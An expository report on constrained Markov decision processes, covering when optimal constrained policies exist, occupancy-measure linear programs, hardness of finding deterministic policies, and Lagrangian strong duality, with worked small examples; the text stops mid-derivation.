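# Constrained Markov decision processes: when optimal policies exist and whether gradient methods find them

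## The constrained decision problem

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models decision-making over time in which an agent tries to maximize its reward while keeping one or more costs within stated limits. Engineers have applied CMDPs to telecommunication networks, where transmitting with more power shortens delays but uses more energy. Csaba Szepesvári (2020) gives other examples in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, among them a government that has to limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive, and a robot that must maintain a success rate at a task while running cheaply and smoothly. Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the basic reference on the theory. Much of the recent interest comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, because researchers want agents that respect safety requirements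 while pursuing a task.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP), the model without constraints, has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action. At every step the agent observes the state, takes an action and collects the reward, and the environment then moves to a new state. For a self-driving car, the state might hold the positions and speeds of the car and the traffic around it, the actions would be steering and braking, and the reward might be the fare for a completed trip. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state are assumed to depend only on the current state and action. This assumption fails if worn brakes change how the car responds and the state doesn't include brake wear. Unless stated otherwise, the numbers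 of states and actions are finite and the agent can see the current state.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, it takes the whole history of states and actions and returns a probability for each available action. Two restrictions matter throughout the theory. A stationary policy depends only on the current state and applies the same rule at every step. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action given the same input. A policy can satisfy either restriction without the other, since a stationary policy may randomise and a deterministic policy may depend on past states and actions. With S states and A actions, there are A^S policies that are both stationary and deterministic, a finite number that grows very quickly with S.

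To compare policies one needs a single number for each, and there are several ways to add up rewards over time. The most common in theoretical work is the expected discounted total,

V_r(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where π is the policy, γ is a discount factor of at least 0 and below 1, and E denotes the average over all the randomness in the starting state, the policy and the environment. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite: with rewards between 0 and 1, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this quantity the effective horizon, since it indicates how far ahead rewards still matter. A discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, and a reward 69 steps away then counts for half as much as an immediate one.

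Discounting is used partly for convenience. *Introductions*, the opening lecture of a University of Alberta course on reinforcement learning theory, acknowledges that the discounted total may not faithfully capture the decision problem at hand, but uses it because the mathematics is simple and many results carry over to other totals. This concern matters more once the problem includes costs. With γ = 0.99, a collision 500 steps into a run counts for less than one per cent as much as a collision at the start, and few car designers would want that weighting.

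The main alternatives avoid this. A finite-horizon total adds up the rewards of the first H steps, usually with equal weight. A long-run average divides that total by H and lets H grow without bound, so only the steady pattern of behaviour matters. The average needs an extra assumption to be well behaved. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, assume that under each policy the process settles into a single long-run distribution over states, wherever it starts. Totals below are discounted unless stated otherwise.

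In an ordinary MDP with a discounted total reward, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. (With a finite horizon, the best action may depend on the number of steps remaining as well as the state.) The agent gains nothing from memory, because the current state already contains all the information relevant to the future. It gains nothing from randomising either, because the value of a randomised choice is a weighted average of the values of the individual actions, which never exceeds the largest of them. A limit on cost undermines the argument about randomising, because taking the best action every time may now exceed the limit.

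### Adding a limit

A CMDP has everything an MDP has, plus a cost c(s, a) for each state and action. The expected cost of a policy, V_c(π), adds up costs in the same way as V_r(π) adds up rewards. Given a number d, the problem is to

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ d.

When there are several kinds of cost, each has its own such inequality, and a policy is feasible if it satisfies all of them. The maximisation is over all policies, including randomised and history-dependent ones.

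The limit d has the same units as the total discounted cost. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that incurs a cost of 0.01 on every step has an expected discounted cost of 1, so a designer who wants at most one unit of cost per hundred steps would set d = 1. Because V_c(π) is an average over runs, individual runs may exceed d even when the policy satisfies the constraint. A limit that must hold on every run is a different requirement and needs separate treatment.

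Papers differ in which direction they write the constraint inequality. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the constraint as above, with costs that must stay below a threshold. Szepesvári instead uses several reward functions, one to maximise and the others to keep above given thresholds. The two forms are equivalent, because a requirement that some reward total be at least b becomes a cost limit if one takes the negative of that reward as the cost and sets d = −b. Belomestny and colleagues in one place use the term "constraint costs" but put lower bounds on them. From here on, this report writes every constraint as V_c(π) ≤ d, whatever form the original paper used.

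### Why state a limit at all

The obvious alternative to a constraint is to subtract a penalty, replacing the reward r with r − w·c for some chosen weight w and solving the resulting ordinary MDP, for which good methods exist. OpenAI illustrated the difference when it released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks for research on safe learning. Suppose a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine before training and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving may be the most profitable policy. In the constrained approach, the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, and the fine rises during training until the car meets that rate.

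The fine is hard to choose in advance because, as Ray and colleagues point out, nobody knows what level of safety it will produce until the algorithm has run. A fine that is too small leads to unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large may stop the agent from learning anything. Ray and colleagues also object, fairly, that even a fine that yields a safe final policy does not ensure safe behaviour during training. As they acknowledge, formulating the problem as a CMDP does not ensure it either, because the definition specifies which final policies are acceptable but not how an algorithm should explore.

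Some evidence of the tuning problem comes from outside sequential decision-making. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a penalty weight sets the trade-off between two quantities but does not control the level that either reaches. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's parameters must be zero. A systematic search for a suitable penalty took seven complete training runs, whereas a constrained method can solve the same problem in one. In another, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to a certain class. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none produced an average of 70%. The 14 smallest gave 54% or lower, and the six largest gave 75% or higher. They then adjusted the weight automatically during training, raising it while the average was below 70% and lowering it while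 the average was above. This method needs a step size, which sets how fast the weight changes, and 15 of the same 20 values worked as step sizes. Accuracy at the target was 84%, against 74% for the nearest penalty run.

Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a working penalty. Their more general point, which holds however fine the grid is, is that others can check a stated limit, and loosening it visibly changes the problem. Lowering a penalty weight also loosens the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning.

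A limit is not always the right choice. Ramirez and colleagues recommend a penalty when a quantity is only a preference, such as smoothness of motion, and no particular threshold is meaningful. A limit also requires someone who can say what level is acceptable.

A more serious criticism is that constraints move the problem of specifying what we want from one function to another without solving it. Designers often get reward functions wrong, and an agent that maximises a mistaken reward can behave badly while scoring well. The same designers write the cost functions, so they can make similar mistakes there. Ray and colleagues reply that the techniques for learning rewards from human judgements can learn costs as well, and they conjecture that separating the two makes safety requirements easier to reuse. For example, a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another,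 while a cost for striking a person applies to both jobs. This is a reasonable argument for keeping two functions, but having two gives no protection against a hazard that the cost function omits, because the agent can cause that harm and still satisfy the constraint.

### The two-action problem

Most of the difficulties in the theory appear in an example small enough to solve by inspection, adapted from one that Szepesvári used to test learning algorithms. There is one state, and each run is a single choice between two actions. The risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, and the safe action has reward 0 and cost 0. The expected cost must be at most 1/2.

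A policy here is just a number p, the probability of taking the risky action. Its expected reward is p and its expected cost is also p, so the problem reads: maximise p subject to p ≤ 1/2. The solution is p = 1/2, with an expected reward of 1/2. (Szepesvári's version is to minimise x subject to x ≥ 1/2, which is the same problem with x = 1 − p.)

No deterministic policy achieves this. Of the only two, always choosing the safe action is feasible but earns nothing, and always choosing the risky action earns 1 but costs 1, which is twice the limit. The coin toss, which was pointless in an ordinary MDP, is therefore necessary to earn any reward within the limit. Memory cannot replace it when a run has only one step. If the choice repeated forever and the limit applied to the long-run average cost, an agent could reach the same average reward and cost without randomness by alternating between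 the two actions. However, it would have to remember its last move, which a stationary policy cannot do.

### Learning a policy by following a gradient

Realistic problems have too many states to list, and their transition probabilities are unknown. Policy gradient methods deal with this by representing the policy as a function with adjustable parameters θ, often the weights of a neural network, and repeatedly changing θ to θ + η·g, where η is a small step size and g is an estimate of the gradient of the return V_r with respect to θ. To compute g, the agent runs its current policy and records its actions and the rewards that followed. The update then makes actions with better-than-expected results more likely. Williams's REINFORCE is an early method of this kind. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999) put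 the gradient into a form suited to such estimation and proved that a version of the procedure converges to a locally optimal policy, one that no small change of parameters improves. In the two-action problem, we can set p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the logistic function of a single parameter. The gradient of the expected reward is then p(1 − p), which is positive for every θ, so the method pushes p past the limit and towards 1. To keep p within the limit, we have to add something to the method, usually a penalty on cost with an adjustable weight called the multiplier.

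### Three questions

We want to know whether a constrained problem has an optimal policy, and whether that policy needs randomness or memory. Answering this took a few lines for the two-action problem, but the general case requires some care.

Whether an algorithm reaches that policy is a separate question. In the two-action problem, a learner has to bring p to exactly 1/2 and keep it there, although neither the reward nor the cost alone singles out that value.

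The constraint may also not be the one we wanted. The policy p = 1/2 meets its limit exactly, and it takes the risky action in half of all runs. That is probably fine if the cost represents a unit of electricity, but if it represents an injury, the designer most likely wanted a different limit.

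## When an optimal constrained policy exists

We could solve the two-action problem by inspection because a single number p described every policy. In a general CMDP, policies can be randomised and depend on the whole history, and they might get arbitrarily close to some reward without any of them reaching it. This can't happen with finitely many states and actions and discounted totals. In that case, if any policy is feasible, some stationary policy is optimal, and a linear program finds it. With infinitely many states there may be no optimal policy, and with long-run averages there may be no stationary policy that is optimal.

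### Occupancy measures

Let μ be the probability distribution of the starting state. The occupancy measure of a policy π is the list of numbers

ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) [ Pr(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ Pr(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ],

one for each state-action pair, where Pr denotes probability when the agent follows π. Each number is the discounted share of time that the policy spends taking action a in state s. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1.

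Expected reward is linear in these shares. At step t it equals the sum, over all pairs, of Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a) · r(s, a). If we multiply this by γ^t, add up over t and collect the terms that belong to each pair, we get

(1 − γ) V_r(π) = Σ ν(s, a) r(s, a),

where the sum runs over all s and a. The same calculation with c in place of r gives the expected cost. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected reward and the same expected cost, even if one of them uses memory and the other doesn't.

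For any policy, however complicated, some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure. The proof in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* constructs it directly. Let ν(s) be the total share of time that π spends in state s, which is the sum of ν(s, a) over actions. The stationary policy π′ chooses action a in state s with probability ν(s, a)/ν(s), and does anything at all in states that π never visits. To check that π′ works, we separate the first step from the later ones:

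ν(s) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ ν(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′),

where P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in state s′. The first term accounts for runs that start in s. Every later visit to s follows some pair (s′, a′) one step earlier, which explains the second term and its factor of γ. By the definition of π′, we can replace ν(s′, a′) with ν(s′) · π′(a′ | s′), and the equations then involve only the state shares and π′. The state shares of π′ satisfy the same equations, for the same reason. Since γ is below 1, the equations have only one solution, so π and π′ spend the same share of time in each state and take each action there equally often.

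For example, suppose the choice in the two-action problem repeats forever with γ = 0.9, and an agent alternates between the actions, starting with the safe one. Its discounted share of risky actions is 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …), or about 0.474. A stationary agent that takes the risky action with probability 0.474 at every step has the same expected reward and cost, but its actual cost varies between runs, while the alternating agent's cost is the same every time.

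### The linear program

Instead of searching over policies, we can now search over occupancy measures. The unknowns are numbers x(s, a) ≥ 0, one for each pair, and the problem is to

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ_a x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′) for every state s,

and Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) d.

Every occupancy measure satisfies the equations in the second line. Conversely, any x that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of the stationary policy obtained by dividing x(s, a) by its sum over all actions in state s. The linear program and the CMDP therefore describe the same problem. Each additional limit adds an inequality like the last.

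Every feasible problem has an optimal stationary policy. Adding the equations over all states shows that the x(s, a) sum to 1, so the set of allowed x is bounded. It is also closed, because all the constraints are equations or non-strict inequalities. A linear function attains its maximum on any non-empty closed and bounded set. The argument doesn't require Slater's condition, that some policy stays strictly within every limit.

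The program has S·A unknowns and, with m limits, S + m constraints. Standard methods solve linear programs in polynomial time, so they suffice for a known environment of moderate size. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations*, an earlier paper by Altman, extends the construction to countably many states and actions. The linear program then has infinitely many unknowns, and Altman develops finite approximations to it.

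### How much randomness an optimal policy needs

The linear program also gives a bound on how many random choices an optimal policy needs. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has a basic one, in which the number of non-zero unknowns is at most the number of constraints, here S + m. Suppose the policy visits all S states. Each state needs at least one action with x(s, a) > 0, which accounts for S of the non-zero unknowns and leaves at most m for additional actions. States that the policy never visits do not change the count, because their equations reduce to 0 = 0. A problem with 1,000 states and two limits thus has an optimal policy that is deterministic in at least 998 states. In the two-action problem, with one state and one limit, the bound allows one additional action, which is the second action in the coin toss.

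In *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996), Feinberg and Shwartz extended the same bound from finite problems to those with countably infinite state spaces and compact action sets. For a set of real numbers, compact means closed and bounded. They also point out a drawback of randomised stationary policies, which is that an agent that randomises in a state must do so again every time it returns there, possibly infinitely often in a run. They therefore prove that there is also an optimal policy that randomises only before some step and is stationary and deterministic from then on, with at most m extra actions due to randomising.

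The repeated two-action problem with γ = 0.9 has such a policy. Suppose the discounted share of risky actions can be at most 1/2. The agent takes the risky action for the first six steps, which uses up a share of 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.469. On the seventh step it takes the risky action with probability 0.59, which brings the expected share to 1/2, and after that it always takes the safe action. The agent needs to randomize only once per run, but a designer might dislike a schedule that puts all the risk at the beginning.

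### The best policy depends on the starting state

Unlike an ordinary MDP, a constrained problem may have no single stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state, as Szepesvári shows with a two-state example. In the left state, the agent can stay, with reward 0 and cost 0, or move right, with reward 1 and cost 1. In the right state, it can only stay, with reward 1 and cost −1, and this negative cost can offset costs elsewhere. The discount factor γ is 0, so only the first step counts, and the expected cost must be at most 0.

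Let β be the probability of starting on the left and p the probability of staying there. The expected reward is 1 − βp, so the agent wants p as small as possible. The expected cost is β(1 − p) − (1 − β), and the limit therefore requires

p ≥ (2β − 1)/β.

When β is above 1/2, the right-hand side is positive and is the best choice of p. This value is 1/3 for β = 0.6 and 2/3 for β = 0.75, and for β = 1 the agent must always stay. When β is 1/2 or less, the limit has no effect and the agent should always move.

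With β = 0.75, the optimal policy earns 0.5 on average. The only feasible deterministic policy always stays left and earns 0.25. The optimal policy uses credits from runs that start on the right to offset the cost of moves in runs that start on the left. If the same policy always started on the left, its expected cost would be 1/3, which violates the limit. A constrained agent trained on one mixture of starting conditions therefore may not be optimal, or even feasible, when deployed on another. Because a constrained optimum can depend on runs that did not happen, it can also violate Bellman's principle that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal, as Haviv showed for long-run problems in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996).

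### Infinite state spaces

The finite linear program no longer applies when the state takes a continuum of values, as a robot's joint angles or a firm's cash reserves do. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2019) gives conditions under which an optimal stationary policy still exists. The conditions require each state's action set to be compact and the problem to satisfy one of two sets of continuity conditions.

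Under the weak version, the average of any bounded continuous function of the next state must vary continuously with the current state and action. At a limit point, rewards may jump up but not down, and costs may jump down but not up. Limits of available actions must also be available. The setwise version restricts only what happens as the action changes with the state held fixed. The probability of every set of next states must vary continuously with the action, and the same restrictions on jumps in rewards and costs apply.

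Unbounded rewards require further conditions. There must be a function w(s) ≥ 1 such that w(s) bounds the rewards from above and −w(s) bounds the costs from below. The discounted total of w after step n must shrink to zero as n grows, uniformly over policies. At each step, the part of the expectation of w that comes from states with w(s) ≥ l must also shrink to zero as l grows, uniformly over policies. If rewards are bounded above and costs are bounded below, w can be a constant and both limits hold.

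The proof resembles the finite one. The continuity conditions make the set of probability distributions over runs compact. They also prevent a sudden drop in expected reward or rise in expected cost in the limit. The set of feasible distributions is therefore also compact, so some policy attains the maximum. A stationary policy with the same occupancy measure does equally well.

Feinberg and colleagues also show how existence can fail, with an example that has no cost limit at all. The agent makes one choice, from the actions 1, 1/2, 1/3, … and 0. After action 1/n, it reaches a state worth n with probability 1/n and otherwise a state worth 1. After action 0, it always reaches the state worth 1. The reward arrives one step later, so action 1/n earns

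γ [ (1/n) · n + (1 − 1/n) · 1 ] = γ(2 − 1/n).

This increases with n towards 2γ but never reaches it. Action 0, the limit of the sequence 1/n, earns only γ. Randomising doesn't help, because an average of numbers below 2γ is also below 2γ. The set of actions is compact and the transition probabilities are continuous, but the last condition on w fails. However large the threshold l, an action with n > l gets an expected reward of 1 (before discounting) from states worth more than l. If the probability of reaching the state worth n is 1/2ⁿ instead, the condition holds and an optimal action exists. The actions with n = 2 and n = 3 both earn 5γ/4, and every other action earns less.

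The failure matters little in practice, since the action with n = 100 comes within 0.01γ of the supremum. It also requires unbounded rewards, and a designer can usually cap rewards.

A continuum of states can remove the need for randomness. With m limits, Feinberg and colleagues obtain an optimal stationary policy that randomises among at most m + 1 deterministic ones. If every individual state has probability zero, both at the start and after any transition, then under slightly stronger conditions some deterministic stationary policy is optimal. In one of their examples, a machine's wear is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent decides each month how much to repair, subject to a limit on total discounted wear. To see why randomising becomes unnecessary, suppose the agent in the two-action problem also observes a number u, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and irrelevant to the reward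 and cost. Taking the risky action exactly when u is below 1/2 meets the limit and earns 1/2, because u provides the randomness that otherwise comes from a coin flip.

### Long-run averages

Discounting kept the previous proofs simple because the term (1 − γ) μ(s) makes the equations for ν depend on where the run starts. For a long-run average, this term disappears. The equations may then have many solutions, including some that no stationary policy can produce from the actual starting state.

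Consider an agent that starts in state A, where waiting has reward 0 and cost 0. It can also move to state B and stay there forever, with reward 1 and cost 1 at every step. The expected long-run average cost must be at most 1/2. If a stationary policy moves with any positive probability at each step, it eventually moves with probability 1, and its average cost is 1. The only feasible stationary policy therefore never moves and earns 0. An agent with memory can do better by tossing a fair coin at the start to decide whether to move at once or wait forever. Its expected average cost and reward are both 1/2.

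Ross and Varadarajan note in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989) that a problem with a limit on expected average cost may have neither an optimal nor a nearly optimal stationary policy. They studied a stricter constraint, under which the long-run average cost of a run must be within the limit with probability 1. This makes the coin toss in the example infeasible, because half of the runs have an average cost of 1, and waiting forever is then optimal. They proved that nearly optimal stationary policies exist if some policy meets the stricter constraint and the problem is communicating, meaning that the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991) extends the result to every finite problem.

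The word "nearly" is necessary even for communicating problems. Suppose the agent can now return from B to A, but the step on which it leaves B costs 1 and earns nothing. If it switches states with probability q at each step, it spends half its time in B, so its average cost is exactly 1/2 and its average reward is (1 − q)/2. With q = 0.01 this reward is 0.495. Smaller positive values of q earn more, but at q = 0 the agent never leaves A and earns nothing. An agent with unlimited memory can reach 1/2 on every run by staying one step in each state, then two, then three and so on, which makes it switch less and less often. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) contains a similar two-state example, based on one by Mannor and Tsitsiklis.

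When the limits apply to expected averages, a policy may need both memory and randomness. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) proves that this is true even for approximate optimality, and that finite memory is enough. The agent with the coin needs only one bit, to remember the result of the toss. Hordijk and Kallenberg had already given an algorithm for computing optimal policies of this general kind in *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* (1984). Optimal policies therefore still exist under average limits, but a stationary policy may not be good enough.

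Much of the literature restores that guarantee by assumption. A problem is unichain if, under every deterministic stationary policy, the process settles into a single set of recurring states. Ross proved in *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989) that unichain problems with any number of average-cost limits have an optimal stationary policy. Both examples above violate the assumption, because the policy "stay wherever you are" can settle in either of two places. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, work with weakly communicating problems, which are communicating apart from some states that every stationary policy eventually leaves for good. An optimal stationary policy may not exist for these problems, so they assume one does, as several earlier papers do, and measure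 their algorithm's shortfall against it. Where that assumption fails, an algorithm that comes close to the best stationary policy may still fall far short of the best policy overall.

### Finding the policy

A proof that an optimal policy exists doesn't establish how long the policy takes to compute. For finite discounted problems, the linear program can be solved quickly, but it relies on randomisation, which some designers want to avoid. Szepesvári gives the example of a website that chooses at random what each customer sees. Controlled pseudorandom numbers make this behaviour reproducible, but no easier to explain or defend. If we require a deterministic policy, the available occupancy measures form a finite set of points, and linear programming no longer applies.

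The problem is then NP-hard, which means that an algorithm that solved it in time polynomial in the problem's size could be used to solve a large class of other problems for which nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm. Feinberg proved this in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000) using the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a set of points connected by one-way roads has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. Szepesvári's version of the argument shows that even deciding whether any deterministic stationary policy is feasible is NP-hard.

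The construction treats each of the N points as a state and each outgoing road as an action. The agent starts at a chosen point and collects one unit each time it leaves that point. A deterministic stationary policy always takes the same road out of each point. If it returns to the start every k steps, its discounted total is

1 + γ^k + γ^(2k) + … = 1/(1 − γ^k),

and if it never returns, the total is 1. The constraints require the total to equal 1/(1 − γ^N) exactly, which takes two inequalities, one from above and one from below. A policy satisfies both only if it returns after exactly N steps. It can't have repeated any other point along the way, because it would then have gone round a smaller loop forever, so it has visited all N points. Deciding feasibility therefore decides whether the round trip exists.

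With N = 4 and γ = 1/2, returning to the start every two, three or four steps gives totals of 4/3, 8/7 and 16/15. A randomised agent can reach 16/15 without a four-step loop, for example by choosing at the start to follow a three-step loop with probability 7/15 and otherwise a path that never returns. Randomisation makes feasibility easy to decide because it lets the agent reach the values between those that deterministic policies can reach.

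With a single limit d, feasibility is easy to check even for deterministic policies. We minimise the expected cost, which is an ordinary MDP problem with a deterministic solution, and compare the minimum with d. Finding the best feasible deterministic policy is still NP-hard.

Even when randomisation is allowed, a separate difficulty arises if costs have different discount factors, as a designer might want when one cost matters over minutes and another over years. A policy then has a different occupancy measure for each discount factor, and the stationary policy constructed earlier reproduces only one of them at a time. In *Constrained Markov decision-models with weighted discounted rewards* (1995), Feinberg and Shwartz proved that a feasible problem still has an optimal policy, but that policy may become stationary only after some number of steps. Feinberg also proved that deciding whether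 a feasible stationary policy exists is NP-hard for problems with S states and 2S − 1 constraints that all have different discount factors. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that deciding feasibility can also become NP-hard when the transition probabilities are uncertain.

NP-hardness rules out fast exact algorithms (unless P = NP), but it often allows fast approximation. Whether it does for deterministic policies was an open question for nearly 25 years, until *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gave an algorithm for problems with one limit and a finite horizon of H steps. The algorithm either returns a deterministic policy that respects the limit and has a reward within ε of the best such policy's, or correctly reports that none exists. The method extends to discounted problems.

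In McMahan's method, the agent minimises cost while meeting a demand for a given total reward, rather than maximising reward within a budget. The current demand becomes part of the state. At each step the agent chooses an action and sets a demand for every possible next state, so that the immediate reward plus the average of the new demands is at least the current demand. Choosing these demands is as hard as the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. McMahan therefore uses the standard remedy for that problem and rounds the demands down to a grid. The rounding can lower the reward slightly, but the costs remain exact, so the policy never exceeds its budget. The policy is deterministic but not stationary, since the agent has to remember its current demand.

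The running time is on the order of H⁷S⁵A/ε³ when rewards lie between −1 and 1. For ten steps, ten states and ε = 0.1, this is about 10¹⁵ operations per action, ignoring constant factors. McMahan describes a faster variant, but the result is mainly of theoretical value. The guarantee also compares the algorithm's policy only with other deterministic policies. In the two-action problem, the best deterministic policy within the limit earns 0, so the algorithm's policy can match it and still earn 1/2 less than the coin toss.

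With two or more limits, even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm has to relax the limits. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) does this by attaching rounded cost budgets to the states. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best deterministic policy that meets the limits exactly, and it exceeds each limit by at most ε. A designer who can't tolerate the excess can lower each limit by ε beforehand, but this loses some reward and works only if the tightened problem is still feasible. The running time grows steeply with the number of limits m, as H^(6m+1) S^(4m+2). McMahan shows that some such growth is unavoidable, because finding a policy that exceeds each limit by at most ε is NP-hard for every ε > 0 when the number of limits increases as a fixed power of the problem's size.

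## Strong duality: when a price can replace a limit

The linear program needs the transition probabilities and a list of every state, and a learning agent usually has neither. Most learning methods therefore charge the agent a price for each unit of cost, which turns the constrained problem into an ordinary MDP. This works only if some price makes the best value in the ordinary problem equal to the best reward in the constrained one. Such a price usually exists for CMDPs if the agent can choose from a rich enough set of policies.

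### The Lagrangian and the dual function

The Lagrangian of a CMDP is

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − d),

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price. An agent that maximises L pays λ for every unit of expected cost above d and receives λ for every unit below it. Since λd doesn't depend on the policy, maximising L for a fixed λ is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. The dual function D(λ) is the maximum of L(π, λ) over all policies.

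R(d) denotes the best expected reward that respects the limit d. A feasible policy has V_c(π) ≤ d, so for every λ ≥ 0 its Lagrangian is at least V_r(π), and therefore D(λ) ≥ R(d). This is called weak duality. The dual problem is to find the lowest of these upper bounds on R(d). The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and R(d), and strong duality means that the gap is zero.

The dual problem is convex for any set of policies, because L is a straight line in λ for each fixed policy and the maximum of straight lines is convex. The dual problem also has only one unknown per limit, however many states there are. Evaluating D(λ) is the hard part, since it requires solving an MDP.

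In the two-action problem, the Lagrangian is p − λ(p − 1/2), or (1 − λ)p + λ/2. The agent maximises it with p = 1 if λ is below 1 and with p = 0 if λ is above 1, so

D(λ) = max(1 − λ, 0) + λ/2.

This falls from 1 at λ = 0 to 1/2 at λ = 1 and then rises again. Its minimum of 1/2 equals the best constrained reward, so the gap is zero. (At λ = 1 every p has the same Lagrangian, so the right price gives the optimal value but doesn't tell the agent which p to use.)

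### Why a zero gap is surprising

Textbook results on strong duality apply to maximising a concave function over a convex set. A constrained MDP is generally not such a problem when written in terms of the policy's action probabilities.

Suppose an agent faces two doors, one behind the other. It opens the first with probability p and, if it does, opens the second with probability q. Only opening the second door has a reward or cost, and both are 1, so the expected reward and the expected cost are both γpq. An agent that never opens a door earns 0, and one that always does earns γ. The policy halfway between them, p = q = 1/2, earns γ/4. A concave function would be at least γ/2 there, so the expected reward is not concave in p and q.

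The feasible set isn't convex either. If the limit is γ/10, the policies p = 1, q = 0 and p = 0, q = 1 are both feasible because their cost is zero. The policy halfway between them has cost γ/4 and is infeasible. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves with a different example that both failures can occur.

### Why the gap is zero

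Altman's book already covered strong duality for finite problems. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved it for continuous states and actions, assuming that rewards and costs are bounded and that Slater's condition holds. Slater's condition requires a policy π̄ that satisfies the limit by some margin ξ > 0, so that V_c(π̄) ≤ d − ξ.

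The proof averages occupancy measures instead of action probabilities. In the example with the doors, averaging the occupancy measures of "never open" and "always open" gives that of the policy p = 1/2, q = 1. This policy earns γ/2, the average of the two policies' rewards. The average of two occupancy measures is always the occupancy measure of some policy. In a finite problem, this follows from the linear equations that define occupancy measures. For continuous spaces, Paternain and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem by Borkar.

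It follows that R is a concave function of the limit. Take two limits d₁ and d₂, with optimal policies π₁ and π₂, and average their occupancy measures with weights w and 1 − w. Expected reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so the resulting policy has a cost of at most wd₁ + (1 − w)d₂ and a reward of wR(d₁) + (1 − w)R(d₂). The best policy for the averaged limit does at least as well:

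R(wd₁ + (1 − w)d₂) ≥ wR(d₁) + (1 − w)R(d₂).

For the last step, Paternain and colleagues cite a general theorem, but with one limit a direct argument is short. The graph of a concave function lies on or below a straight line that touches it at d. Let λ* be the slope of that line, which can't be negative because loosening a limit never lowers the best reward. Any policy π is feasible for the limit V_c(π), so

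V_r(π) ≤ R(V_c(π)) ≤ R(d) + λ*(V_c(π) − d).

Moving the last term to the left gives L(π, λ*) ≤ R(d) for every policy, and hence D(λ*) ≤ R(d). Weak duality gives the opposite inequality, so D(λ*) = R(d). Slater's condition means that limits slightly stricter than d are also feasible, so the touching line can't be vertical.

The proof also shows that the multiplier is the rate at which the best reward rises as the designer loosens the limit. In the two-action problem, R(d) = d for limits between 0 and 1, so the slope is 1, the same as the multiplier found earlier.

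The theorem places few conditions on the reward and cost functions, so it applies to some problems that don't look like CMDPs at first. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) replaces each reward r with t − max(t − r, 0)/β, which penalises rewards below a threshold t. For any fixed t, this is another bounded reward, so the duality gap is zero.

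### What Slater's condition adds

In a finite problem, the duality gap is zero even without Slater's condition, because the CMDP is a linear program, and a linear program with an optimal solution has a dual with the same optimal value. Yu and colleagues note a similar theorem for long-run averages, in which feasibility is enough for strong duality if the problem is weakly communicating.

Without Slater's condition, the set of optimal prices may be unbounded. Suppose the limit in the two-action problem is 0 instead of 1/2. No policy has a negative cost, so Slater's condition fails. The dual function becomes max(1 − λ, 0). Its minimum is 0, which is the correct value, but every λ ≥ 1 attains it.

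With a continuum of actions, there may be no finite price that can replace the limit. Suppose the agent chooses a number a between 0 and 1, with reward a and cost a², and the limit is 0. The only feasible choice is a = 0. At any price λ ≥ 1/2, the agent does best with a = 1/(2λ), which gives a Lagrangian of 1/(4λ). Raising the price brings this value as close to 0 as we like, but at every finite price the agent still chooses a > 0 and violates the limit.

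Ding and colleagues derive a bound on λ* from Slater's condition in two steps. Let λ* minimise D. Since D(λ*) is a maximum over all policies, it is at least the Lagrangian of the Slater policy π̄, and strong duality then gives

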